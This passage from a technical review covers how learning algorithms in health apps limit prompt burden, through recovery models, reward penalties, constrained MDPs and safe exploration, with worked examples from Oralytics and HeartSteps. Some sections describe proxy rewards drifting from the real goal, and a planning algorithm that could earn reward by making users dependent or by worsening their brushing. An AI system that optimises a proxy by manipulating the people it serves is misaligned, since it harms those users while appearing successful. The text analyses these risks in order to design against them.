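Here u_t is 1 if the app prompts the person that day, and d_t is 1 if the person follows the recommendation. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of today's level carries over to tomorrow. If b is negative, being prompted is tiring in itself. Following the recommendation can also be tiring, which makes c negative, or build a habit, which makes c positive. The higher x is, the more likely the person is to respond.

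Suppose a is 0.8, b is −0.3 and c is zero, and the person would respond to half of all prompts when fully rested. If the app sends a prompt every day, x settles at −0.3/(1 − 0.8) = −1.5, and the person responds to only 18% of them. After a week without prompts, the chance of a response recovers to about 42%.

Prompting every other day would raise the response rate to 34%. The person would then respond about 1.19 times a week, compared with 1.28 times for daily prompts. Halving the number of prompts therefore reduces responses by only 7%, which most people would probably consider a good trade. An algorithm that counted only responses would still choose daily prompts over this schedule. A recovery model helps an app predict the effects of burden, but someone still has to decide how much burden is acceptable.

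Pulick and colleagues limit prompts only by capping recommendations at one a day. Their algorithm, UCB-BOLD, learns each patient's numbers and plans ahead. They prove that its regret, the reward it loses compared with a planner that had those numbers from the start, grows roughly with the square root of time. If the number of days quadrupled, the total loss would about double, so the average loss per day would shrink.

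The proof assumes that the numbers describing each patient never change, that random variation is bounded and independent from day to day, and that the app observes the engagement level every day. The last assumption is hard to meet in an app meant to reduce burden. Pulick and colleagues expect to measure engagement through daily check-ins, which are also interruptions, and people who are fed up are the most likely to skip them. The algorithm is also optimistic by design. When it is uncertain how tiring a prompt is, it plans using a favourable estimate, so a patient may have to become tired before the algorithm corrects that estimate.

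The team tested UCB-BOLD on simulated patients based on data from a trial about sitting at work. In the worst outcomes, its average loss was a third to a half of the next-best method's, though simpler methods were good enough for some types of patient. This is promising for long programmes, but the team has not yet published a trial in which UCB-BOLD sent prompts to real people. Until then, a designer could use a recovery model to time prompts and a separate counter to limit their number.

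### Protecting people or rationing staff

Some budgets exist because staff time is limited. Meng and colleagues contrast their work with field studies in which bandit algorithms chose which participants a health worker should call to keep them interested in a health programme. A limit on those calls can look much like a limit on prompts, but it doesn't protect the people being called.

To protect people, a limit on prompts has to apply to each person separately. Suppose a programme has 1,000 participants and enough staff to make 100 calls a week. Calling the same 20 people every weekday would stay within the staff limit, but those 20 might find it unbearable.

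The two kinds of limit also differ in what should happen to unused capacity. If health workers have ten calls left on Friday, it makes sense to offer them to someone who might benefit. If a person has received only one of three permitted prompts by the evening, the app has no reason to send two more just to reach the limit. Liu and colleagues' scoring rewards an algorithm for using as much of its budget as possible. That suits a trial that needs data on prompts, or a service with staff time to fill, but a designer who only wants to limit burden should not count an unsent prompt as a loss.

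A programme that uses calls and automated prompts needs both limits. It can first rule out anyone who has reached their personal maximum, counting calls and prompts together, then share the available calls among the rest. If it later doubles its staff, it can double its weekly calls, but the personal maximum should stay the same unless there is evidence that people are comfortable with more.

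## Penalties in the reward and limits on cost

An app limited to three prompts a day can still send three that do almost no good. To prevent this, the learning algorithm has to weigh each prompt's burden against its benefit. A designer can subtract a penalty for burden from the reward, so that the algorithm favors a prompt only when its benefit exceeds the penalty. Alternatively, the designer can record burden as a separate cost and have the algorithm maximize reward while keeping the total cost under a limit.

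### The Oralytics penalty

Trella, Zhang and colleagues, in *Reward Design for an Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, explain how they built a penalty into the Oralytics reward. They define brushing quality, Q, as the seconds a person spends brushing minus the seconds spent pressing too hard. They cap it at 180 so that the algorithm gains nothing from over-brushing. The reward is

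R = Q − C,

where C is the cost of the action. If the app sends nothing, C is zero. If it sends a prompt,

C = ξ₁ × [B > 111 and A > 0.5] + ξ₂ × [A > 0.8].

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it isn't. B is the person's average brushing quality over the past 14 decision times, or one week. A is the dose, here the share of those decision times when the app sent a prompt. Both averages give more weight to recent decision times, with the latest counting about 2.6 times as much as the oldest.

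The ξ₂ penalty applies to anyone who has recently received a great many prompts. The ξ₁ penalty starts at a lower dose but applies only to people who already brush well, because the team expected them to find prompts more annoying. Experts on the team chose the thresholds. The figure of 111 seconds was the median brushing time in an earlier study of 32 people.

The team planned to set ξ₁ and ξ₂ to 100 each and to reconsider as more data came in. Suppose the app sends a prompt at every decision time to someone who brushes well and has just had a week without prompts. With both settings at 100, the first six prompts carry no penalty. The penalty is 100 per prompt from the seventh and 200 from the eleventh. For someone who brushes badly, there would be no penalty until the eleventh. If a prompt adds ten seconds of brushing, a penalty of 100 is ten times its benefit.

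The penalty is a rough guess at how much a prompt reduces later reward, which a bandit does not account for. An algorithm that planned ahead would estimate that reduction and send a prompt only if the immediate gain exceeded it.

### How the team chose the size of the charge

The team compared penalties by simulating trials of 72 people with 140 decision times each. It based the simulated people on 13 real people who had used the toothbrush without receiving prompts, so it had to assume how well prompts would work. Once a simulated person had received too many prompts, the effect of later prompts shrank for a week by 20%, 50% or 100%, depending on the version of the simulation. If the app was sending fewer prompts by the end of the week, the effect recovered. Otherwise, it shrank again.

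Trella and colleagues tried values of ξ₁ and ξ₂ from 0 to 180 and ran 100 simulated trials for each pair. They judged each pair by average brushing quality and by the quality of the person at the 25th percentile. Using no penalty gave the worst results on both measures in all three versions. In the version with the strongest habituation, average quality was about 84 seconds without a penalty and about 96 seconds with the best one.

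Larger penalties worked better when habituation was stronger, but people at the 25th percentile did best with ξ₁ at zero because they rarely brushed well enough to incur that penalty. Setting both parameters to 100 was a compromise.

This test favoured the penalty, because the simulated people tired of prompts under exactly the conditions that triggered it, including the same thresholds. Real people have their own thresholds. If someone gets fed up at a dose of 0.3, the app can keep prompting them without being penalised.

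The penalty also affects the policy only through the weighted sum that Oralytics used to estimate a prompt's benefit. The penalty jumps at a threshold but the weighted sum can't, so the algorithm spreads the penalty across a range of doses. As a result, it tends to underestimate the benefit of prompts just below the threshold and overestimate it just above.

This affects how to interpret what the system learned. Trella and colleagues found good evidence that it learned to favour evening prompts for people who had averaged about 28 seconds of brushing, had received prompts 20% of the time and hadn't opened the app the day before. It learned the opposite for mornings when people had averaged about 100 seconds, had received prompts 45% of the time and had opened the app. To check whether these patterns were due to chance, the team compared them with 500 simulated trials in which prompts had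 no effect in the state concerned. A third pattern, for people who brushed badly in the morning, failed this check.

The result for people who brushed well doesn't establish that prompts failed to improve their brushing, because the algorithm learned from a reward with the penalties already subtracted. Neither penalty applies at 100 seconds and a dose of 45%, but penalties in nearby states may have lowered the estimate. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) distinguishes brushing quality, which the team wants to improve, from the reward, which the team can change to help the algorithm learn. Trella and colleagues explain that the trial's main analysis uses brushing quality for this reason.

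### The HeartSteps correction

Instead of fixing the charge in advance, the HeartSteps algorithm estimated the later loss from data. Liao and colleagues start each person's dose, X, at zero and update it at every decision time:

X_{t+1} = 0.95 × X_t + 1 if the app has sent any suggestion since the last decision time,

X_{t+1} = 0.95 × X_t otherwise.

A suggestion that adds 1 to the dose today therefore still adds 0.77 tomorrow and 0.17 a week later. Someone who got a suggestion in every interval would approach a dose of 20. Messages that interrupt sitting also count, although several messages in one interval add only 1. The team tried various decay rates on data from the first trial. With slow decay, the dose had a significant influence on how well suggestions worked, and the team chose a rate of 0.95.

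Ordinary Thompson sampling sends a suggestion with the probability that its benefit is above zero. HeartSteps instead used the probability that the benefit is above η(X), the estimated loss of later reward at the current dose. Suppose the estimated benefit is 0.05 on the algorithm's logarithmic step scale, with a standard error of 0.10. Without η, the probability of sending is Φ(0.5), or 0.69. It falls to 0.5 if η is 0.05 and to 0.31 if η is 0.10.

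Every night, the system recalculated η with a simplified model of the person's future. In this model, location, weather and availability vary at random whatever the app does, and only the dose responds to suggestions. The system used the model to estimate the best total reward possible from then on if the app sent a suggestion and if it didn't. The difference between the two, after discounting, is η. The system averaged this estimate with one from the first trial.

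The team used simulations to choose how much later rewards should count. A discount of 0.9 per decision time did best in all three rounds. At that rate, a reward counts for 59% of its value after a day and 2.5% after a week. A correction with this discount responds to burden over the next few days and largely ignores burden that builds up over weeks. The best weight for the person's own data was 0.5, 0.75 or 0.1, depending on the round, so the first trial gave little guidance on which weight to use.

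In simulations based on the first trial's 37 participants, this algorithm earned more reward than an ordinary Thompson sampling bandit for 29 of them. The correction may not explain all of the improvement, because the new algorithm was also more robust to a wrong model of how much people walk without suggestions.

Pilot data from eight people in the second version were less encouraging. One participant's response to suggestions began to weaken around 10 July 2019, after many suggestions, but the probability of sending one didn't noticeably start to fall until 16 July, about 30 decision times later. For another participant, the estimated benefit fell below zero, yet the probability stayed between 0.2 and 0.4. Liao and colleagues thought this range was probably too high and the correction should have responded faster, and they began revising the algorithm.

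### Limiting cost instead

With either kind of penalty, the number of prompts a person gets depends on the size of the penalty and on how much good the prompts seem to do, so the designer doesn't set it directly. In a constrained Markov decision process, the designer sets a limit on prompts, and the algorithm works out the penalty needed to meet it.

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, set out the standard form. A Markov decision process models repeated choices in which each action earns a reward and affects which state comes next. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with its own limit:

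maximise the expected total reward, subject to (expected total cost i) ≤ d_i for every cost i.

One cost might count prompts, and another might count days on which the person reports a low mood.

Suppose a walking app may send an average of one prompt a day. It can send prompts in three contexts: a free evening (A), a lunch break (B) and an ordinary moment at work (C). The table gives the gains in extra minutes of walking.

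| Context | Times a day | Gain per prompt | Best probability of a prompt | Prompts a day | Gain a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4.5 | | | 1 | 6.5 |

The best policy sends prompts where they help most. It always sends one in A, which uses half the limit, and uses the other half in B, where it can send a prompt only half the time. It never sends one in C. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy for a constrained process may have to choose at random, as this one does in B, to meet a limit exactly.

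To find such a policy, an algorithm can combine the reward and the limit in one expression, called the Lagrangian:

L = reward − λ × (cost − limit).

The multiplier λ, which is never negative, is subtracted from the reward for each prompt. Here the right value of λ is 5, so a prompt has a net value of 3 in A, zero in B and −3 in C. Because the net value in B is zero, the algorithm can send prompts there with whatever probability meets the limit. λ also measures how much walking is lost because of the limit. Raising the limit from 1 to 1.1 prompts a day would add 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 minutes.

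A fixed penalty can't do this. With any penalty between 2 and 5, a prompt is worth sending every time in A and B, so the person gets 1.5 a day. With any penalty between 5 and 8, a prompt is worth sending only in A, so the person gets 0.5 a day. Even a penalty of exactly 5 needs a separate rule to decide what happens in B.

In practice, the algorithm doesn't start with the right price and has to adjust it:

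new λ = old λ + α × (observed cost − limit), or zero if that is negative.

Suppose λ starts at 4, α is 0.6 and the update is weekly. The person gets 1.5 prompts a day, so λ rises by 0.3 each week and reaches 5.2 after four weeks. When λ is 5.2, the person gets 0.5 prompts a day, so λ drops back to 4.9. From then on, the weeks alternate between 1.5 and 0.5 prompts a day. The average approaches one prompt a day, but the person got too many for the first four weeks.

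### Choosing between a penalty and a limit

Setting a penalty requires deciding how many minutes of walking would justify one interruption. Most people would find it easier to say how many prompts a day they will tolerate. A limit is also less sensitive to mistakes about the benefit. If a prompt in B adds 6 minutes of walking instead of 5, a penalty of 5 leads to 1.5 prompts a day, while a limit of one prompt a day still keeps the number at one.

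However, a limit does little for people who barely benefit. If somebody gains only a tenth as much as in the table, the best policy under the limit still sends one prompt a day, for a total gain of 0.65 minutes, because without a penalty even a small gain makes a prompt worth sending. With a penalty of 1, it would send this person nothing. The same penalty would not change the policy for the original person, since prompts in A and B are still worthwhile and the limit still holds the total at one. It therefore makes sense to use a small penalty together with a limit.

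The example leaves out habituation by assuming that a prompt in one context doesn't weaken the next. A full constrained Markov decision process can include habituation, but the algorithm then has to learn how prompts change people, which takes more data than one person provides.

Designers should also check how a constrained algorithm adds up costs over time, because the standard formula discounts later costs. If each day counts for 5% less than the day before, a limit of one prompt a day becomes a discounted total of 20. An app could then send an average of half a prompt a day for the first month and 2.8 a day from then on, and still meet the limit. Limiting the plain count over a fixed period, such as a week, prevents this.

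### What an average limit permits

Suppose an app has 1,000 users and a limit of one prompt a day on average across all of them. It could send 900 people 0.5 prompts a day and the other 100 people 5.5, since

(900 × 0.5 + 100 × 5.5) / 1,000 = 1.

Doing this could increase an algorithm's reward if those 100 people responded best to prompts. They may also be the ones who find it hardest to ignore their phones.

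An average can hide harm over time as well. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) criticises expected-cost limits for averaging the danger of one moment over the whole sequence. A car has to keep a safe distance from other traffic at every moment, because a safe average distance won't prevent a crash. Similarly, a limit of one prompt a day on average would allow seven on Sunday and none for the rest of the week.

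Other kinds of limit fix some of these problems. The table applies each to the app with 1,000 users.

| Limit | Example | Does the app meet it? | What the team needs to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | One prompt a day across all users | Yes | The total number of prompts |
| Per person | One prompt a day for each user | No, 100 people get 5.5 | A separate record for each person |
| Probability | At most 10% of users get more than three a day | Yes, exactly 10% do | Enough people to estimate how common the event is |
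| Worst tail | The most-prompted 10% average at most two a day | No, they average 5.5 | Enough people to estimate the average among the worst-off |

A *per-person limit* requires the expected cost to stay below the threshold for every individual. A limit on prompts is easy to check because the app can count them, but a limit on a harm such as low mood is much harder. If someone's weekly mood score has a standard deviation of 1 point, reliably detecting a drop of half a point takes about 63 weeks with prompts and 63 without, or more than two years. For most harms of this kind, a team can't tell in time whether it is meeting the limit.

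A *probability limit* requires that the chance of a bad event stay below some level. Kushwaha and colleagues show how to fit this into a constrained process by giving the event a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0, so that the expected cost is roughly the event's probability. Lower limits take more data to verify. To support a claim that an event affects fewer than 1% of people, a team needs about 300 people without a single case. With no cases, a trial the size of Oralytics could rule out only rates above about 4%.

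A probability limit also doesn't account for how bad the event is. In the example, the 100 people could each get 50 prompts a day without breaking the limit. A *tail limit* prevents this by capping the average cost among the worst-off group, a measure called conditional value at risk. This limit needs even more data when the team has to estimate the cost, because only the worst cases contribute to the estimate. In a trial with 79 people, the worst-off tenth is about eight people. Kushwaha and colleagues add that tail limits often don't fit the standard mathematics of constrained processes and need specialised algorithms.

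Even a tail limit is an average over a group. If 95 of the 100 most-prompted people got 1.8 prompts a day and the other five got 5.8, the group would average two. For anything the app can count, a strict maximum for each person is simpler and protects everyone. Probability and tail limits are more useful for harms that a team can estimate only across many people, such as a severe drop in mood.

### A reward that stops tracking the benefit

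All of these methods assume that the reward measures something worth increasing. If it doesn't, a cost limit reduces the number of prompts, but the algorithm still optimizes for the wrong goal. Kushwaha and colleagues treat choosing the right reward as a separate problem from constraining costs, and an app's designers need to solve both.

Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues describe a reward of this kind in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) for LowSalt4Life 2, a trial of an app that helps people with high blood pressure eat less salt. When the phone detects that someone has arrived at a grocery store or restaurant, the app can send a notification. For the first two months, it sends one with a probability of 80%. Half of the people who get notifications then switch to a version that learns when to send them.

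The team wanted to reward low-salt choices, but no sensor can detect them. Asking people about every meal would burden them, many would not answer, and the answers might be inaccurate. Laboratory measures of salt intake weren't feasible at the moment of choice. The team therefore rewarded the algorithm whenever the person opened the app within 30 minutes of arriving.

In the first few months, opening the app is a reasonable *proxy*, meaning a measurable substitute for the real goal. Someone who opens it in a restaurant is probably looking up a low-salt dish. But if the app succeeds, people learn which dishes to choose and no longer need to look them up. Gonzalez and colleagues expect that by the final month, a person may eat well without opening the app. A notification might still be a useful reminder, but the algorithm would get no reward for it and might send too few. The team accepted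 this risk because fewer notifications would also reduce burden and habituation.

That is a fairly safe way for a proxy to fail, but the same reward could also lead to too many notifications. Someone who looks up a salty meal and orders it anyway counts as a success. Someone who opens the app to turn notifications off might also count, unless the team excludes those visits. In both cases, the algorithm would learn that notifications work on this person.

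The system also has few chances to detect a change. Gonzalez and colleagues expected each person to make two to four visits a week to shops and restaurants, or roughly 17 to 35 in the first two months. About a fifth of those visits, between three and seven, would occur without a notification, to provide a comparison. To limit computing costs, the algorithm updates only twice for each person, after two months and after four. It therefore cannot adjust to a habit that forms in the fifth month.

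The team plans to assess the proxy after the trial, which will help future users but not the participants. An app in long-term use could check the proxy sooner by measuring salt intake in a random sample of users every few months. If notifications still increased app use in that sample but no longer reduced salt intake, the team would know to change the reward.

### Earning reward by changing the person

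A learning system can also raise its reward by changing the person in ways nobody intended. The guilt messages in the step-count app are a simple example. A system that plans further ahead has more ways to do this.

Suppose a salt app can send two kinds of message over 50 restaurant visits. Teaching messages explain which dishes are usually salty. They lead people to open the app on 50% of the first ten visits, but on only 20% of the next 40, because by then people have learned what to order. The other messages just tell people to check the app before ordering, and people do so on 45% of all 50 visits.

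Teaching messages lead to 5 + 8 = 13 openings, and the others lead to 22.5. An algorithm that maximises openings over all 50 visits would therefore keep people dependent on the app. A bandit that considers only the present visit would start with teaching messages, since 50% is more than 45%. It might switch once people stopped opening the app, but by then they would have learned what to order.

An algorithm needs to consider later effects to avoid wearing people out, but this also lets it earn reward by making them dependent. HeartSteps partly avoids this problem because its correction accounts for the future effects of suggestions only through the dose. The algorithm can therefore learn that too many suggestions reduce later walking, but it gets no credit for making someone more reliant on the app. Liao and colleagues suggest that later versions might also use measures of engagement to estimate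 delayed effects. That could detect burden sooner, but giving the algorithm credit for raising engagement would weaken this protection.

The Oralytics reward would also be riskier with an algorithm that plans ahead. Suppose an app sends a prompt at 60% of decision times to someone who averages 115 seconds of brushing. With ξ₁ at 100, the average reward is 115 − 0.6 × 100 = 55. If the person's brushing slipped to 105 seconds, the penalty would no longer apply and the average reward would rise to 105. A planning algorithm could do better still by sending fewer prompts, as the team intended, but if it failed to find that solution, it would have an incentive to make the person's brushing worse. Oralytics's bandit doesn't have this incentive because it ignores how a prompt affects later brushing. A team that replaces a bandit with a planning algorithm should therefore redesign the reward too.

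A limit on the number of prompts wouldn't prevent any of this, since the app could still send one message a day that builds dependence. The team could assign such messages a separate cost, but somebody would first have to recognise and label them, and it would then be simpler to remove them from the library.

Dependence is hard to detect while everyone still has the app. In the salt example, people who rely on it and people who have learned to manage alone might eat equally well. To tell them apart, a team could pause the app for a randomly chosen group near the end of a trial and measure their salt intake. If it rose sharply, the app would have helped them only while they kept using it, and the algorithm's good score on app openings would not have revealed this.

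## Keeping exploration within limits

The walking app had a limit of one prompt a day, but it sent 1.5 a day for the first four weeks while it searched for the right penalty. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes likewise meet their limits only once learning has settled, and may break them before then. To protect people while the system learns, a designer has to limit exploration itself.

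No method can keep exploration within limits without prior knowledge, because the first action would be a guess. Methods for safe exploration differ mainly in what the designer has to know before the system delivers its first intervention.

### Keeping up with a baseline

A *conservative bandit* compares the learning system with a baseline policy that the team already accepts as safe enough. At every point, the system's total reward must be at least a fixed share, such as 90%, of what the baseline would have earned. Before trying a new action, the algorithm calculates what its total would be in the worst case consistent with the data. If that total is too low, it uses the baseline instead.

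Suppose the baseline is one reminder every evening, which leads to r seconds of brushing a day. The app has no data on a new schedule, so it assumes the worst, a day with no brushing at all. After n baseline days, it can try the new schedule for a day if

n × r + 0 ≥ 0.9 × (n + 1) × r,

which holds once n reaches 9. Nine baseline days must therefore come before one exploratory day. If that day brings the usual brushing, the app has lost nothing and can explore again the next day. If the person doesn't brush at all, the app has to wait for nine more baseline days.

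The wait depends heavily on the assumed worst case. If the team is confident that a bad schedule would reduce the day's brushing by at most a fifth, one baseline day is enough, but the guarantee fails if the team is wrong. The algorithm also needs the baseline's average reward, which must not drift. If brushing varies by 60 seconds from one evening to the next, nine evenings give an average with a standard error of 20 seconds, so even the baseline is uncertain at first.

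The main problem for people is that the guarantee covers total reward. After 90 ordinary days, the app could cause ten days in a row without brushing and still have 90% of the baseline's total. If it adds up reward across all its users, one person in ten could stop brushing altogether. Restarting the count for each person every week would prevent both, but it would allow a loss of only 0.7 of a day's reward per week, so the app could never try a schedule that might lead to a day without brushing.

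Unless the reward includes the burden of prompts, someone who brushes their teeth as usual but gets steadily more annoyed counts as a success. A conservative bandit is therefore most useful when the main risk is losing the benefit of a service that already works, and it needs a separate limit on the number of prompts.

### Expanding from a safe start

Another family of methods starts from a few situations known to be safe and adds neighbouring ones as evidence comes in. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, use the example of a rover on Mars that must avoid steep slopes. The rover measures the safety of the ground it stands on, with some error. It also has a known limit on how quickly safety can change with distance. A new location qualifies if

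(lowest plausible safety at a nearby location) − (maximum change per metre × distance) ≥ the safety threshold.

The rover must also be able to reach the new location through safe ground and get back again.

A designer could use the same rule to choose how many prompts to send each day. Suppose a person rates their comfort with the app out of 10, their average rating must stay at 5 or above, and the designer assumes that each extra daily prompt lowers the average by at most 2 points. At one prompt a day, the person's ratings average 8, with a margin of error of 0.5, so the lowest plausible average is 7.5. The app may try two prompts a day, which would keep the average at 5.5 or above, but not three, which could lower it to 3.5.

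This is slow. If ratings vary by 1.5 points from day to day, the app needs about 35 daily ratings to reach a margin of 0.5. If comfort then averages 7.2 at two prompts a day, the app needs about 216 more ratings to reach the margin of 0.2 required before it can try three. Collecting those takes seven months of daily questions. Each question interrupts the person, whose tolerance may well change in that time. A guarantee that holds at every check would need even wider margins.

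Murali and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their algorithm never enters an unsafe location. The proof requires a safe starting point, a known limit on how fast safety changes, and a known result for every movement. The last requirement is reasonable for a rover, which ends up further north when it drives north, but nobody can say in advance how a fourth reminder will affect a person. Irritation may also rise suddenly, since someone can tolerate two prompts a day and delete the app at three.

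The evidence comes from simulation. On a 40 × 40 grid of real Martian terrain, Murali and colleagues report 1,979 certified safe locations and no violations, compared with 674 locations and one violation for an older method. The grid has 1,600 cells, about a sixth of them unsafe, so 1,979 can't be a count of distinct cells, and the size of the improvement is unclear.

For systems that send people prompts, the most useful part is the requirement that the system be able to return from any state it explores. If someone deletes the app or blocks its notifications, the system can't undo the mistake. Even without a proof of safety, a designer can keep the system well away from these states by having it send fewer prompts when someone starts dismissing them unread.

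### Acting on the pessimistic estimate

Pessimistic methods choose a policy only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the rate of an unwanted outcome is below the limit. Suppose a team wants no more than 2% of people to mute the app in any week, and one of the 100 people in a week-long test of a new policy mutes it. The best estimate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs up to about 5.4%, so a pessimistic method would reject the policy. If the true rate is 1%, bringing the upper end below 2% takes around 800 person-weeks of data. That is roughly what the whole Oralytics trial provided, with 79 people for ten weeks each.

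The app can't collect those 800 weeks of data on a policy it isn't allowed to use. Pessimistic methods therefore rely on a model that predicts the costs of untried policies from the results of tried ones, and they need at least one policy that is safe from the start.

Many of these methods combine pessimistic estimates of cost with optimistic estimates of reward. Among the policies that pass the cost test, the algorithm chooses those that might turn out very good, so it explores where it could learn something useful. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes DOPE, a 2022 method that uses this combination to guarantee both safety and eventual good performance, but only for small problems in which the algorithm can list every state.

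Vignola and colleagues designed a version for larger problems. Their algorithm draws a set of models that all fit the data so far, then looks for a policy that stays under a slightly lowered cost limit in every model. For a prompting app, one model might describe a person who isn't bothered by reminders and another a person who soon tires of them, and the policy would have to stay under the limit for both. As data rule out models, the algorithm can choose from more policies.

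This method met the cost limit in every episode of two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. A version that used only the average prediction broke the limit in both tasks. Health apps that rely on the average alone could fail in the same way, because an average prediction exactly at the limit leaves a substantial chance that the true cost is above it.

Vignola and colleagues then tested the method on a remote-controlled car that had to drive around tyres. Over three repeated training runs, the method improved on the starting policy and kept the cost, defined as the energy lost in collisions, below its limit. A policy therefore counted as safe even if the car hit the tyres, as long as it did so gently or seldom enough.

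Their proof assumes a particular statistical model and a number of samples that can be very large. The car used neural networks instead, and the simulations used fewer samples than the proof requires. The results suggest the approach still works under those conditions, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

### Returning to a cautious policy

Wendl and colleagues start from a policy that is too cautious to perform well but reliably keeps costs low. Their algorithm, SOOPER, tries more ambitious actions and returns to the cautious policy before the cost budget runs out. At each step, it adds up

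- the cost so far in this episode;
- the highest plausible cost of the proposed action and of following the cautious policy afterwards.

If the total reaches the budget, SOOPER follows the cautious policy instead of taking the proposed action.

Suppose an app has a weekly budget of 10 burden points and a person has used 6. Following the cautious schedule for the rest of the week would add at most 3 more. An extra prompt that could add 0.5 would bring the maximum possible total to 9.5, so the app may send it. One that could add 1.5 would bring it to 10.5, so the app returns to the cautious schedule.

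SOOPER also plans in a simulation built from its data. Any simulated plan that would trigger the cautious policy stops there and receives only the reward that policy would earn. This steers the algorithm toward plans that do better without using up the budget.

Under its assumptions, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within budget in every episode with high probability. It was the only method tested that stayed within the limits throughout learning on all five simulated tasks, with five training runs per task. On a remote-controlled car, it roughly doubled the reward of the cautious policy it started from.

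Health teams often already have a policy that could serve as the cautious one, such as the fixed schedule from an earlier trial. But Wendl and colleagues assume that the cautious policy keeps costs low from every state, including states reached through exploration. If a week of extra prompts has left someone ready to delete the app, going back to one prompt a day may not stop them.

Another obstacle is that trials with people can produce much less data. The car made 60 decisions a second, so in under three seconds it made as many as an Oralytics participant faced in ten weeks. In another SOOPER experiment, the cautious policy came from 2 million steps recorded in a simulator, whereas the 79 Oralytics participants had 11,060 decision times in total.

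Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. also divide learning into episodes and reset the system after each one. Someone can put the car back at the start, but a person who tires of prompts during one episode is still tired of them when the next begins. Both teams list learning without resets as an open problem.

### Why a quiet day doesn't cancel an overloaded one

Some algorithms come with a proof that total violations stay small, but the meaning depends on how the proof adds them up. Suppose the limit is three prompts a day, and a person gets five on Monday and one on Tuesday. If the proof uses

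Σ (cost − limit),

the two days contribute +2 and −2, and the total violation is zero. The person still had a bad Monday.

The walking app shows how much this can hide. After its first four weeks at 1.5 prompts a day, it alternated between a week at 0.5 and a week at 1.5. Over a year, it would be under the limit for 24 weeks and over it for 28. If quiet weeks cancel overloaded ones, the total violation is only 14 prompts. Counting the overloaded weeks alone, with

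Σ max(cost − limit, 0),

gives 98 prompts, and the number keeps growing as long as the app runs.

An algorithm can reduce this stricter total by changing its policy gradually. Suppose that, as the walking app's penalty λ rose past the gain from a prompt, the probability of sending one fell smoothly instead of dropping from 1 to 0, following

1 / (1 + exp(−(gain − λ) / 0.5)).

With the same starting point and weekly updates, the app would approach one prompt a day without overshooting. The person would get about 12 prompts above the limit in total, nearly all in the first few months.

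Müller and colleagues proved a bound of this stricter kind in *Truly no-regret learning in constrained MDPs* (2024), using a related smoothing technique. The bound grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero, but violations can still occur early on. Vignola and colleagues therefore list the method among those that may break limits during learning.

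SOOPER and the sampling method go further by applying the limit to each episode, so a quiet week can't make up for an overloaded one. But a quiet day can still make up for an overloaded one in the same week. The limit also applies to the expected total, so a particular week can exceed it by chance. For the number of prompts, a designer can avoid both problems with a counter that blocks the fourth prompt of any day. For a harm the app can't count, the team should at least choose an episode short enough that a person wouldn't mind the harm being averaged over it.

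### What deployed systems do instead

Nearly all the evidence for these methods comes from simulated control tasks, with a few runs on small cars. Teams that send prompts to real people have mostly used simpler methods to control early learning.

One way to limit exploration is to start with an informative prior, an estimate based on earlier data. Liao and colleagues built theirs for HeartSteps from the 37 participants in the first trial. If a feature of the situation had clearly changed how well suggestions worked, the prior used the estimated effect. Otherwise, they set the prior's estimate to zero and halved its standard deviation, so that the feature would have little influence unless a participant's own data gave strong evidence for it.

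A prior matters most in the first few days. Suppose an app has sent a reminder on two evenings and withheld it on two others, and the person happened to brush 60 seconds longer after the reminders. With the variation assumed earlier, the standard error of this difference is also 60 seconds. Thompson sampling without prior information would send the next reminder with probability 0.84. If earlier data suggest that the effect is probably within about 10 seconds of zero (a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10), the probability is only 0.57, so the four noisy observations barely affect what the person receives.

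But the same prior delays the response to harm. If, over 18 occasions with a reminder and 18 without, the person brushes an average of 20 seconds less after a reminder, the probability of sending another is 0.33 with the prior and 0.16 without it. The risk is greater when the prior comes from people unlike the current participants, as in HeartSteps, where healthy adults supplied the prior for people with hypertension.

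Pooling data across people also makes early estimates more stable. Once 20 people had joined Oralytics, each week added 280 decision times to the shared data, compared with 14 for an algorithm learning from one person.

The Oralytics policy changed only on Sundays, so an odd result on Monday couldn't affect anyone's prompts that week, and by Sunday it was one of many new records. But a bad policy could also stay in place for up to 14 decision times per person. HeartSteps updated its policy every night, so it could react sooner but had less new data for each change.

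A team can also end exploration on a fixed date. Liao and colleagues describe a weight-loss study that chose one of three types of support twice a week for 12 weeks. It used the first 10 of the 24 decisions to explore and the other 14 to provide whichever type looked best. This limits the number of experiments on each person, but ten decisions divided among three options are too few to identify the best one reliably.

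### Clipping and its two purposes

HeartSteps kept the probability of sending an activity suggestion between 0.1 and 0.8. If the algorithm calculated 0.02, for example, the app used 0.1.

Clipping lets the system keep learning. If bad luck in the first weeks lowered the probability of a reminder to 0.01, the person would get only one or two over 140 decision times. That is too few for the system to correct the mistake, or to detect that reminders had become useful after the person started a new job. With a minimum probability of 0.1, the person would get about 14.

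Researchers also need both prompted and unprompted moments to measure afterwards whether the prompts worked. When an app sends prompts with probability π, the precision of this comparison depends on π × (1 − π), which is largest when π is 0.5 and falls towards zero as π approaches 0 or 1.

Yao, Brunskill and colleagues (2020), in *Power Constrained Bandits*, used this to work out how much clipping a trial needs. *Power* is the probability of detecting an effect that really exists. To reach a target power, every probability must stay between

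π_min = (1 − √(1 − 4Δ)) / 2 and π_max = (1 + √(1 − 4Δ)) / 2.

Here Δ is larger when behaviour is more erratic, and smaller when the trial has more people, more decision times or a larger effect to detect. If Δ is 0.16, the limits are 0.2 and 0.8. Doubling the number of participants halves Δ and widens the limits to about 0.09 and 0.91. In a trial with 140 decision times, this lowers the minimum expected number of prompts per person from 28 to 12, so the trial can send fewer prompts to people who don't benefit.

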